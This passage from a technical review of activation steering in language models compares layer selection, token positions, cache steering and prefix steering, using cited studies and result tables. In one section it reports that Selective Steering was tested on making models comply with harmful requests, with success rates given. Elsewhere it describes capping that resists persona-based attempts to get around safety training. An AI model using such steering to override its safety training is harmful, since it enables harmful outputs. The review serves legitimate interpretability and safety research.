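| Change in matching answer's probability, α = 1 | +9.1 points | +8.0 | −0.6 | −20.3 | −30.3 |
| Rise in perplexity, α = 1 | 2 | 5 | 160 | 810 | 810 |
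| Rise in perplexity, α = 1/√K | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The last two rows use the same layers, so the coefficient accounts for the collapse. This trait was unusually fragile, producing 915 of the study's 942 explanations whose perplexity rose by more than 100, all of them with a coefficient of 1.

Across all traits, both models and both coefficients, steering the best single layer corrected 140 answers and spoiled 12. Steering the best five layers corrected 228 but spoiled 249.

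### Steering every layer

At a coefficient of 1, steering all 32 layers reduced Llama's average probability of the matching answer from 78% to 51%. On five of the six sets of questions, the result was between 50.0% and 50.5%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also score about 50%, because the matching answer is "yes" for roughly half the questions and "no" for the rest.

In Llama, steering all 32 layers with a coefficient of 1/√32, or about 0.18, raised the average to 87%. So steering every layer with a larger coefficient did harm because the total edit was too strong.

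Aya's average stayed within about a point of its unsteered value with either coefficient, but individual examples show that steering could have a large effect:

| Question about | Model | Matching answer | Unsteered | All 32 layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating allies | Aya | Yes | 8% | 16% | 100% (19–21) |
| Consciousness | Aya | No | 25% | 12% | 88% (14–16) |
| Creating allies | Llama | Yes | 1% | 100% | 99% (14–16) |
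| Christianity | Llama | No | 15% | 7% | 73% (11–13) |

All these edits used a coefficient of 1, so steering all 32 layers of Aya included the same edit at layers 19 to 21 that almost completely changed the first answer. Edits at the other 29 layers must have counteracted it. Edits at different layers can have opposite effects. On the consciousness question, steering layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered the probability of the matching answer to 4%, while steering layers 14 to 16 raised it to 88%.

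The success with all layers in Llama is weak evidence that steering every layer works, because "yes" was the matching answer and the average results suggest that the edit made Llama give the same answer to every question. On the Christianity question, where "no" was the matching answer, the same kind of edit failed and Llama's explanation was a string of exclamation marks. Nelwan and Wicaksono also chose questions on which their own method succeeded, so the examples aren't a random sample.

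### LayerNavigator

Sun and colleagues choose layers without any trial steering. They give each layer a score

S = D + C

and steer the K layers with the highest scores. D, for discriminability, is the share of the variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the two groups. C, for consistency, is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual difference vectors.

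D and C are closely related to d′ and agreement (A), the two measures for choosing a single layer. With two groups of equal size, D = d′²/(d′² + 4). If the difference vectors have similar lengths, C is approximately √A. A layer with d′ = 2.5 and A = 0.25 would score about 0.61 + 0.50 = 1.11. Like d′ and agreement, the score takes very little compute, but it is calculated for each layer separately and doesn't measure whether the chosen vectors overlap or oppose each other.

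Nguyen and colleagues compared LayerNavigator with choosing layers at random on six sets of persona questions. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer, with the result for random layers in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 66.7% | 73.8% (70.5%) | 81.4% (75.4%) | 75.1% (73.4%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.6% | 81.3% (80.0%) | 84.9% (83.8%) | 86.4% (85.8%) |
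| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 64.3% (63.9%) | 64.2% (62.0%) | 66.2% (61.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% (85.6%) | 86.1% (85.9%) | 85.0% (85.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 83.4% (83.1%) | 83.1% (83.0%) | 81.8% (82.9%) |

LayerNavigator beat random choice in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but by less than a point in six of those. Adding a third layer helped some models and harmed others, which is hard to interpret because the total strength also increased. Nelwan and Wicaksono got the same averages for the 8B Llama model. With LayerNavigator's three layers, Aya averaged about 87%, the same as without steering.

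LayerNavigator can also miss good layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, three layers chosen by a version of TopoSteer, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, raised the average to 79.7%. That version, which first rescales every difference vector to length one, beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons. The main version of TopoSteer won seven and lost seven, so neither method is clearly better overall.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the choice of the next layer should account for how later layers react to earlier edits. They steered one layer, ran the contrasting examples through the steered model, and recomputed all the vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. With LayerNavigator, this raised or lowered the averages by at most 1.3 points. This may be because the first edit shifts the positive and negative examples equally, so their difference changes only through non-linear reactions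 in later layers. For two or three layers at this strength, recomputing hardly seems worth the effort.

### Choosing layers by a threshold

Instead of fixing the number of layers in advance, Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, steer every layer that passes a test. They make a difference-of-means vector at each layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine to the others. Calling this direction d, they steer a layer only if

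(μ₊ · d)(μ₋ · d) < 0

so the two group means must lie on opposite sides of zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both groups are near zero in the early layers, clearly on opposite sides in the middle, and less far apart in the late layers.

The method was tested on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to see whether it could make them comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests, compared with 39% and 13% under two earlier methods. Perplexity stayed within the limit of 2 at all 36 steering angles tried on each model. Accuracy on five small benchmarks was the best or second best among the methods compared.

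It is unclear how much of this comes from the choice of layers. All three methods rotate activations instead of adding a vector, and Dang and Ngo also corrected the rotation formula so that it preserves the activation's length.

The sign test may not suit plain addition either. Group means of 12 and 8 fail it, although they are four apart, while means of 0.1 and −0.1 pass. The position of zero matters for a rotation, which turns activations around zero, but adding a constant vector moves both groups by the same amount wherever they are.

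*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector to classify the examples the vector was computed from, and steers the layer only if the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.7.

*RAPTOR* (2026) deals with accumulation directly. It goes through the layers in order and skips any whose probe is unreliable. At each remaining layer, a probe with weights w and offset b estimates the probability that the activation shows the concept. If this is below a target p, the smallest coefficient that reaches the target is

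α = (log(p/(1 − p)) − w · h − b) / (w · v)

For a target probability of 90%, the required probe score is 2.2. If the current score is 0.2 and w · v = 0.5, the coefficient α is 4. If that edit carries forward and raises the next layer's score to 2.0, the coefficient there is 0.4, assuming w · v is the same. Recalculating α at each layer keeps the edits from accumulating, though the output may not match the probe's prediction, as in the speech recognition models.

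### A different set of layers for each question

Since the best single layer can vary between inputs, the best set of layers may vary too. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question and used the known matching answer to choose the best set. They analysed the questions on which the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%.

Searching over whole sets of layers was mostly unnecessary. Testing each layer alone and steering at the top three gave 93–100% of the set search's gain in Llama, depending on the trait, and 68–98% in Aya.

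Both searches need the matching answer, which isn't available when the model is in use. The researchers therefore extended Gadgil and colleagues' predictor, which picks one layer for each prompt, to rank all the layers. Steering at three layers chosen by the extended predictor achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 65% in Aya.

Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing whether to push towards "yes" or "no". Steering Llama at the best layers for a different question with the same matching answer kept 89% of the gain on average. For one trait, the desire to maximise impact, the gain was 33 points with a question's own layers, 30 with layers from a question with the same matching answer, and 13 with layers from a question with the opposite one. Two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer, might therefore do nearly as well. The study didn't measure the traits in free text,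 and it's unclear what the equivalent would be there.

The complete system also sets the number of layers to steer. It predicts the matching answer from the prompt, then adds layers in ranked order, running a short test after each one. It stops when the predicted answer's probability no longer rises or when "yes" and "no" are no longer more likely than other words. It used 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. In Llama, perplexity rose by an average of 5.6, compared with 9.4 when three layers were always steered. Nearly all of this improvement came from the fragile trait, creating allies, where the steering gain also fell from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

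### Capping instead of adding

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steer several layers without adding a fixed vector. Their axis is the mean activation when a model acts as its usual assistant minus the mean when it plays other characters. A low projection on the axis means that the model has drifted away from the assistant role. At each chosen layer, they apply

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

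where v is the axis, taken here to have length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. With τ = 10, an activation with a projection of 4 receives 6v, and one with a projection of 12 stays as it is. They call this activation capping, although here it sets a minimum.

Capping accumulates across layers differently from addition. If a cap at one layer raises the projection and later layers preserve the change, the next cap adds little or nothing, so you can't measure the total strength of capping by multiplying the number of layers by a coefficient.

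Lu and colleagues searched over the position and width of a block of neighbouring layers and over four values of τ:

| Model | Layers in model | Widths tried | Chosen layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 4, 8, 16 | 46–53 (8 layers) | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8, 16, 24 | 56–71 (16 layers) | 0.71–0.90 |

The best τ in both models was the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of assistant and role-play responses, close to the assistant's average projection. These settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

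The researchers report that capping had useful effects only when they applied it at several layers at once. In the same paper, though, adding the axis at a single middle layer reduced harmful answers and changed how readily the models took on other roles. This is probably because the researchers could increase the coefficient when adding the vector, whereas a cap never moves an activation beyond τ. If later layers lower the projection again, only another cap can restore it.

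### When one layer is enough

In Nelwan and Wicaksono's Llama tests, the first steered layer produced most of the gain, even with the best layers for every question and a coefficient of 1 at each. It raised the average probability of the matching answer by 9.9 points, the second added 5.3 and the third about 2.5. The gains had to shrink somewhat, because the average had already reached 93% with two layers.

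On questions with room for improvement, a third of the best sets found by exhaustive search in Llama and 61% in Aya included one of the model's first three layers, where steering has almost no effect. In those cases, two layers were practically as good as three.

One layer is a sensible starting point for a difference-of-means vector, and it is enough if some coefficient produces the required behaviour while keeping the text coherent. Several layers are worth trying if the edit fades before it reaches the output, or if the method limits how far it can move each activation. Dividing the single-layer coefficient by the number of layers gives a safe first coefficient for each layer. Each set of layers then needs its own search over strengths, because a set that fails at a coefficient of 1 may work well at 0.2.

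## Steering the prompt, the generated text or both

After choosing a layer, we must also decide which tokens to apply the vector to. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the four usual choices: all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all generated tokens, and every token.

### How the vector reaches the output

An attention head computes a key and a value from each token's activation. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The model stores both in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it generates a new token.

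If we add a vector to a prompt token's activation at the output of layer ℓ, the token's keys and values change at every layer above ℓ. These changes stay in the cache for the rest of the answer.

The model predicts the first token of the answer from the last prompt token's final-layer activation, so steering that token shifts the first prediction directly and all later ones through attention. Steering earlier prompt tokens affects the answer only through attention.

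Adding the vector to a generated token directly shifts the prediction of the next token and puts another set of changed keys and values in the cache. The model predicts the first generated token at the last prompt token, so steering only generated tokens leaves that first token unsteered and has no effect when the whole answer is a single letter.

The table shows how these routes change with the length of the answer, assuming a 20-token prompt and attention spread evenly over all tokens.

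| Steered tokens | Predictions shifted directly | Attention on steered tokens after 5 generated tokens | After 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | First only | 80% | 10% |
| Last prompt token | First only | 4% | 0.5% |
| All generated tokens | All except the first | 20% | 90% |
| Every token | All | 100% | 100% |

Real attention heads concentrate on a few tokens, so the percentages are only illustrative. But for many heads, the effect of steering the prompt should still fade as the answer grows, while the effect of steering generated tokens should build up.

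Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that repeated steering compounds across layers and tokens until the model is "oversteered". Steering only one layer limits this compounding. The layers below are unaffected, so for a given text, steering shifts each token's activation at the steered layer by exactly αv, however long the answer is. The build-up happens in the layers above and in the text itself, since a model that has written three sentences about weddings is likely to keep writing about them even without the vector.

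Researchers usually add the vector with a hook, a function that runs whenever a layer produces its output. The hook receives the whole prompt on the first forward pass and one new token on each later pass, so a hook that modifies everything it receives steers every token. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with hooks on three layers. We can remove the hook after the first pass to steer only the prompt, or add it after the first pass to steer only generated tokens.

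### How the breaking point changes

Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat towards concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at each example's last token, then multiplied it by a factor. The top of the range they explored was the smallest factor at which most outputs became corrupt, meaning nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols.

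| Steered tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 |

These factors are rough breaking points, so a safe coefficient would be well below them. They are multiples of the difference of means, not relative strengths, and each covers two different layers. But the rows for one model use the same vectors, so the ratios between their factors are informative.

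The steering factor could be 10 to 16 times as large when applied only to the last prompt token as when applied to the whole prompt before it caused damage. This is roughly what we would expect if the damage depended on the total amount added, since a short question with its chat template may have one or two dozen tokens.

The limit for generated tokens doesn't fit that explanation. Gao and colleagues steered up to 32 of them per answer, yet the limit was the same as for a single prompt token, possibly because the prompt's keys and values stayed intact and the model could still process the question normally. The answers were also short, so repetition had little time to set in. Still, a factor of 80 is surprising, because Panickssery and colleagues used multipliers of only ±2 in their sample free text when they steered the tokens after the prompt in the same Llama model. Panickssery's vectors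 came from answer letters and may have been much longer.

If the damage from steering the prompt and the answer added up, the breaking point for steering every token in Gemma would be 1/(1/5 + 1/50), or about 4.5. The reported value is 3, which suggests that steering both does more damage than the sum of the two, although the factors are too coarse to be sure. A coefficient needs retuning whenever the steered tokens change. For example, a factor of 20 is below the limit for steering the last prompt token but nearly seven times the limit for steering every token.

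### Behaviour and quality at different positions

A fair comparison would tune the strength separately for each choice of tokens, then measure both behaviour and quality. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, come close to this, but with trained vectors instead of differences of means. For each concept, they take 72 instructions x with answers y that include the concept. They then adjust the vector v and coefficient α together to minimise

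−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), with h ← h + αv at the chosen tokens

Training sets both the steering vector v and its strength α to make the example answers as probable as possible. Each choice of tokens to steer therefore gets its own strength, and a new concept doesn't require a new coefficient search. The method still needs one search for the learning rates and starting values at a given layer. The researchers analysed what happens as models get wider and found that a higher learning rate for α requires a proportionally lower one for v.

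Each steered answer received three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table gives the overall score followed by the concept score, averaged over ten concepts per model.

| Steered tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
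| All prompt tokens | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

Steering the whole prompt brought out the concept most strongly but gave the worst answers overall. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score in all three models. However, each score is the best from a grid of training settings, so the two scores in a table cell can come from different steered models.

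On a larger set of concepts (500 for Gemma and 100 for Qwen), steering these four tokens scored higher than steering every token in Gemma-2-2B (0.76 vs. 0.74), Gemma-2-9B (0.86 vs. 0.82) and Qwen (1.05 vs. 0.92). The advantage in the Gemma models is small.

The difference in capability was much larger. Bao and colleagues gave the models arithmetic problems while steering them towards unrelated concepts. The prompts included five worked examples and were about 1,000 tokens long.

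| Model | Steered tokens | Concept score | Relevance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (79% unsteered) | Every token | 1.18 | 1.09 | 11% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.33 | 1.94 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B (93% unsteered) | Every token | 0.96 | 1.32 | 9% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.51 | 1.97 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (97% unsteered) | Every token | 1.02 | 1.19 | 7% |
| | Two + two prompt tokens | 1.02 | 1.91 | 78% |

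Steering four tokens did less harm in the Gemma models, which is unsurprising because it also had much less effect on the text. Qwen provides the better comparison, because the two methods had equal concept scores. Only 7% of Qwen's answers were correct when every token was steered, compared with 78% when four prompt tokens were steered. These percentages somewhat understate accuracy, since a model steered towards programming sometimes wrote code that would compute the right answer, and this was counted as wrong.

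Perhaps the vector for every token was simply too strong. To test this, the researchers reduced its coefficient after training. They also measured how well steering held up when the user's instruction told the model to avoid the concept. These are the results for Qwen:

| Steered tokens | Coefficient | Correct arithmetic answers | Overall steering score when told to avoid the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
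| Every token | 100% | 7% | 0.91 |
| Every token | 80% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Every token | 50% | 82% | 0.15 |
| Four prompt tokens | 100% | 78% | 0.71 |

At similar steering scores (0.67 and 0.71), the model still solved more than twice as many problems with four steered tokens as with every token steered. Lowering the coefficient therefore doesn't remove the disadvantage of steering every token, though training the vector for the lower strength might have helped. Steering every token at full strength is still the most resistant to opposing instructions.

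The advantage of steering fewer tokens also depends on the task. On exam questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 55% with four steered tokens and 54% with every token steered, compared with 74% without steering.

Attention maps suggest why steering every token can do so much harm. In one example with Gemma-2-2B, it made tokens attend heavily to the start-of-text token and less to the words of the question and answer. Steering four prompt tokens left most of the attention pattern intact. The example used a single instruction and a single concept, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is.

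These results may not carry over to difference-of-means vectors. The vectors trained for four prompt tokens had cosine similarities below 0.25 with those trained for every token, so the two kinds point in quite different directions. Bao and colleagues conclude that one kind can't easily replace the other. However, a difference-of-means vector can work on the prompt alone. Gao and colleagues brought out the target concepts in their main experiments by applying one to all prompt tokens.

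### Matching the place of extraction

Adding a steering vector at the same kind of token it was extracted from should move the activation towards values the model naturally produces there. At other kinds of token, parts of the vector may be irrelevant or harmful. For example, a vector from the prompt boundary may include information about how to begin an answer, which is of little use in the middle of a sentence.

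Researchers often ignore this and still get results. Im and Li make their free-text vectors at the last token of each answer and describe steering all generated tokens as common practice. Xenos and colleagues average activations over prompt tokens, then add the resulting vector during generation.

Cache steering, the method of Belitsky and colleagues, matches the two places deliberately. They wanted small models to reason step by step, so they wrote pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer. At the final prompt token, they recorded the keys and values at every layer and averaged the differences to get Sᵏ and Sᵛ. To steer a new prompt, they let the model read it and then edit the cache once, at a single token:

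K ← K + cᵏSᵏ

V ← V + cᵛSᵛ

The edit can cover every layer without building up, because the model doesn't process the cached vectors any further.

The final prompt token's key and value enter the cache only when the model processes that token, so editing them afterwards is too late to affect the first word of the answer. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model reads the edited cache entry while processing this extra token, so the edit affects the answer from its first word and stays at the same place in the template as during extraction.

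Cache steering beat ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 83.1% of a set of science questions correctly without steering, 84.6% with activation steering and 85.6% with cache steering. Average answer length rose from 156 to 297 tokens, so the edit changed how the model answered even where accuracy barely moved.

However, the comparison changes several things at once, since cache steering edits keys and values at every layer, while activation steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer. The main ablations vary the number of examples and the coefficients but not the position, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from using the same kind of token for extraction and steering. Using the same kind for both is a sensible default, but it hasn't been shown to be the best choice.

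Cache steering may also work better for changing an answer's style than its topic. When Bao and colleagues used it to insert concepts into Qwen's answers, it scored 0.18 overall, compared with 0.92 for a vector trained for every token. They took the coefficients from the earlier work without tuning them, so cache steering might score higher with tuning.

Moving the edit by a single token can change how well steering works. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steers models as they write multiple-choice questions, so that the correct answer appears under B instead of A. Steering at the second-to-last token had a much stronger and more stable effect than steering at the last. The paper suggests that vectors made at the last token contain less information about where the answer will go. If so, the result depends on where the vector was made as well as where it was added.

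Written instructions don't affect all tokens equally either. Heyman and Vandeputte found that in some layers, an instruction to show a trait mainly changed the first few tokens of the question. In other layers the change was broader, and the most affected tokens were fairly consistent from layer to layer. Adding one vector to the whole prompt therefore changes many tokens that an instruction would barely change.

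To separate the effects of where a vector is extracted and where it is applied, we could extract one vector at the prompt boundary and another from the average over responses, then apply each separately to the last prompt token and to generated tokens. Each of the four combinations would need its own coefficient.

### Chat templates

"Last token" can refer to different positions in different papers. In a chat model, the template usually adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message, such as the word "assistant" and a newline. Belitsky and colleagues work at the last of these tokens, while *Asking Forever* (2026), which uses steering to prolong conversations, adds its vectors at the final token of the user's turn.

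Bao and colleagues steer four template tokens in Gemma: the start-of-text marker, the marker that opens the user's turn, the word "model" and the newline after it. These tokens are the same for every prompt, but the last two can carry information about the question because they come after it.

This may explain why steering the last four tokens produced more of the concept than steering the first four in every model. The last prompt token also directly affects the first prediction, whereas the first token of a text often has an activation with such a large norm that adding a fixed vector hardly changes its direction.

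Printing the tokenised prompt is a good way to check which tokens the code steers. If shorter prompts in a batch are padded on the left, positions near the end are easiest to find by counting back from the last token, while counting from the start requires skipping the padding. Changing the template, for example by adding a system message or a reasoning block, can also change which tokens the code steers.

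### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt. If the software keeps the key-value cache between turns, the tokens of those answers retain their steered keys and values. If it discards the cache and processes the whole conversation again, a hook that skips the prompt no longer steers those tokens. Two programs can therefore give different results with the same vector and coefficient. In both cases, the text generated under steering remains in the context.

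Xenos and colleagues tested 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, keeping the cache throughout. They used five concepts with six opening prompts each, and limited each reply to 300 tokens. They tuned the steering on the first reply, then asked follow-up questions that required information from the model's earlier replies. The table compares the first three replies with the last three.

| Method | Replies with the concept | Fluent replies | Both |
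|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues' vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt asking for the concept | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

One steering vector keeps only the part of the difference of means that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. Text generated with the system prompt lost the concept over time, but text steered with either this vector or the full difference-of-means vector did not. The difference-of-means vector failed instead because the text became repetitive.

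Difference-of-means steering might have stayed fluent for longer in these conversations at a lower strength. A third of its early replies were already not fluent, so the chosen strength was nearly too high from the start. The model also always picked the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely, so the steering may not break down in every long conversation.

The experiment doesn't show whether the steered cache or the repetitive text caused the decline. Reprocessing the same conversation without the vector and then letting the model write the next reply would help separate the two causes. If that reply were still repetitive, the text alone would be enough to sustain the problem.

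Steering a single token per turn limits the build-up. *Asking Forever* does this by reapplying its vectors at the end of each new user turn, for up to nine turns. The number of steered tokens then grows by one per turn instead of by the length of each reply. Reapplying the vector also keeps a steered token close to the new answer, which may matter because Bao and colleagues' four-token steering had little effect on the smaller Gemma model when the prompt was long. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) instead steers a random fraction of tokens, which also reduces the total amount of steering. With any of these methods, a coefficient tuned on single replies needs retesting on conversations as long as those the model will have.

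## Steering only the first tokens, or varying strength from token to token

Adding the same vector to every generated token is simple, but the steering may not need to be equally strong throughout. A model that has begun a refusal or an Italian sentence will often finish it without further steering. Researchers have therefore tried adding the vector only to the first few tokens, or changing its strength from token to token.

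### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add an ordinary steering vector at the last prompt token, continue for a fixed number of tokens and then stop. They call this Prefix Steering. If t = 0 is the last prompt token and t = 1, 2, … are the generated tokens, the coefficient is

α_t = α₀ for t < k, and 0 afterwards

With k = 1, only the last prompt token receives the vector. With k = 5, the first four generated tokens receive it too.

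The idea comes from prompting. An instruction adds a few tokens only at the start, yet it can guide the whole answer because later tokens attend to it. Zhu and Zhu asked whether changing an existing token could affect attention the way adding a new one does.

In symbols, the weighted average that an attention head outputs is

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here vⱼ and kⱼ are the value and key of token j, d is the number of coordinates in a key, and q is the query, a vector the model computes from the attending token.

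Suppose the last prompt token has weight 3, and an extra instruction token after it would have weight 1. Their combined weight would be 4, and their weighted average value would be three quarters of the prompt token's value plus one quarter of the instruction token's. If steering raises the last prompt token's weight from 3 to 4 and gives it that average value, the head's output is the same as with the extra token.

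Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a single vector can give a token both the right value and the right attention weight, provided some direction changes the weight without changing the value. In the example, they first add a quarter of the difference between the two tokens' activations, which gives the right value. They then add enough of the value-neutral direction to correct the weight.

The theorem covers only one head in one layer, holds the reading token and the rest of the context fixed, and leaves out positional encoding and normalisation. The vector also depends on the query, so it keeps working for another reading token only if the change in query leaves certain relative attention weights the same.

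Matching many heads at once is harder. For example, a layer might have activations of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads of size 128, each with its own keys and values. Matching one attention weight and 128 value coordinates in every head imposes 4,128 conditions, but the vector has only 4,096 numbers, so generally no vector can match every head exactly.

In OLMo 3 7B, which does use positional encoding and normalisation, the mismatch was very small at the query used to fit the vector and grew as the query moved away from it. It also tended to grow with the number of instruction tokens or steered tokens. A vector fitted to imitate a safety instruction partly aligned with a difference-of-means vector for safety. This makes the comparison with prompting plausible but doesn't show that an ordinary steering vector at one token can control a whole answer.

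### Trading positions against strength

A shorter intervention can use a larger coefficient. Suppose we want to replace a vector added with strength λ at many positions by the same vector added with strength β at only one of them. If the attention weights stayed fixed, the first edit would shift a head's output in proportion to λ times the total weight on the steered positions. The second would shift it in proportion to β times the weight on the single position. Setting these equal gives

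β* = λ × (attention weight on all steered positions ÷ attention weight on the single one)

With λ = 0.1, a total weight of 0.6 and a single-token weight of 0.06, β* = 0.1 × (0.6 / 0.06) = 1. If k positions have equal weights, β* = kλ.

The rule is approximate because steering changes the keys, which changes the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu's bound on the error grows with the vector's effect on the attention scores. It also contains a term in β², so the guarantee is weaker when one token that receives little attention is steered in place of many.

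A test of the rule on 100 harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B compared steering 128 tokens at λ = 0.1 with steering a single token at several strengths. Of these strengths, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output between the two.

However, the required strength rises as the answer gets longer. With a 20-token prompt and evenly spread attention, β* is 6λ after five generated tokens and 181λ after 180. If full steering added the difference of means once, the last prompt token would need 181 times that vector, well beyond the breaking points of 50 and 80 that Gao and colleagues found for this token. The rule also covers only the effect on later tokens through attention, whereas full steering shifts each generated token's own prediction directly. So if steering one token controls a long answer, it probably doesn't do so by reproducing the effect of full steering at every step.

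### Results on four models and five tasks

Zhu and Zhu tested steering on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three tasks, they steered towards positive sentiment, politeness and refusal of harmful requests, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to give its final answer inside a LaTeX box in one task and in plain text in the other. They measured capability in these two tasks by the share of correct answers.

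They tried relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 at nine depths. They used 50 tuning examples to look for the setting that most increased the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. Short and full steering used the same layer but could use different strengths. They repeated the tests with COAST, a method that rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length, and limits changes to other features.

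Steering only the first one or five tokens often gave much of the control of full steering while preserving more of the model's capability. Steering one token generally preserved capability best, while steering five gave stronger control but reduced capability somewhat more. In the 7B OLMo model, steering beyond a short prefix made responses to harmful requests only modestly safer and further reduced exam accuracy. Full steering controlled behaviour more strongly in some settings, so it may be the better choice when control matters more than accuracy.

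The size of the advantage is uncertain because the strengths tested were a factor of ten apart. Perplexity can climb steeply between c = 0.3 and c = 1, as it did in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests. If the best strength for full steering was between 0.1 and 1, this search would have missed it.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering controlled safety and plain-text answers more strongly. Zhu and Zhu suggest that instructions to use plain text are harder to follow because the models already tend to box mathematical answers.

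### What carries the effect forward

The formatting tasks are the best evidence that a brief edit can have a lasting effect, because the format appears only after the model has finished reasoning. Zhu and Zhu couldn't tell how the effect persists that long. The steered token's keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them. But the edit also changes the first words of the answer, and the model may only be continuing from those words. In their example of a refusal, the first word after steering was "Sorry", which may have been enough to produce the rest of the refusal.

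Copying the opening words into a fresh, unsteered run would help separate the two explanations. If the model still refused, those words alone would be enough to cause refusal.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) found in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* that steering only the first generated token almost never made Mistral 7B answer in the target language. To steer the model, they recorded the outputs of all attention heads after worked examples in the target language and after examples in English, and added the difference to the model's activations.

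In one case, a model steered towards Italian was asked in English for two types of desert. Its first word was "Due", Italian for "two", but it continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". The steering wasn't strong enough to keep the answer in Italian once "Due" could be read as English.

This ambiguity can't explain every failure, since first-token steering also failed for Chinese. Scalena and colleagues tried coefficients only up to 4, so the strength may have been too low. First-token steering did well only for safe and formal answers, which the model already gave by default. Zhu and Zhu's results are more encouraging, but a behaviour that has to persist in every sentence needs to be tested separately.

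### Letting the strength fade

The coefficient can fall gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The table shows the sum of the coefficients over 512 steered tokens, in multiples of the starting value α₀.

| Rule | Coefficient at token t | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | α₀ | 512 |
| Linear decay, K = 512 | α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) | 257 |
| Exponential decay, τ = 128 | α₀ · e^(−t/τ) | 126 |
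| Five-token prefix | α₀ for t < 5, then 0 | 5 |
| One-token prefix | α₀ for t = 0, then 0 | 1 |

With Zhu and Zhu's value of τ, even the exponential schedule adds 25 times as much steering in total as steering only the first five tokens with the same α₀.

Scalena and colleagues found that linear decay kept most of the steering effect and gave lower perplexity than a constant coefficient with the same starting value. This isn't surprising, because linear decay halves the average strength. A constant coefficient of half the size would be a fairer comparison.

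Their perplexity measure is also a poor guide to fluency. It measures how well the steered model predicts the answer the model gave after seeing worked examples. In the desert example, the fluent English answer scored 26.75 above the baseline, while a nonsensical string of Italian words, produced with a constant coefficient of 4, scored only 5.09. The measure therefore partly reflects whether the model adopted the target language.

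Zhu and Zhu compared both kinds of decay with constant steering and short prefixes in OLMo 3 7B. Constant and gradually changing strengths gave more control in several settings, but none consistently beat the short prefixes on both control and capability.

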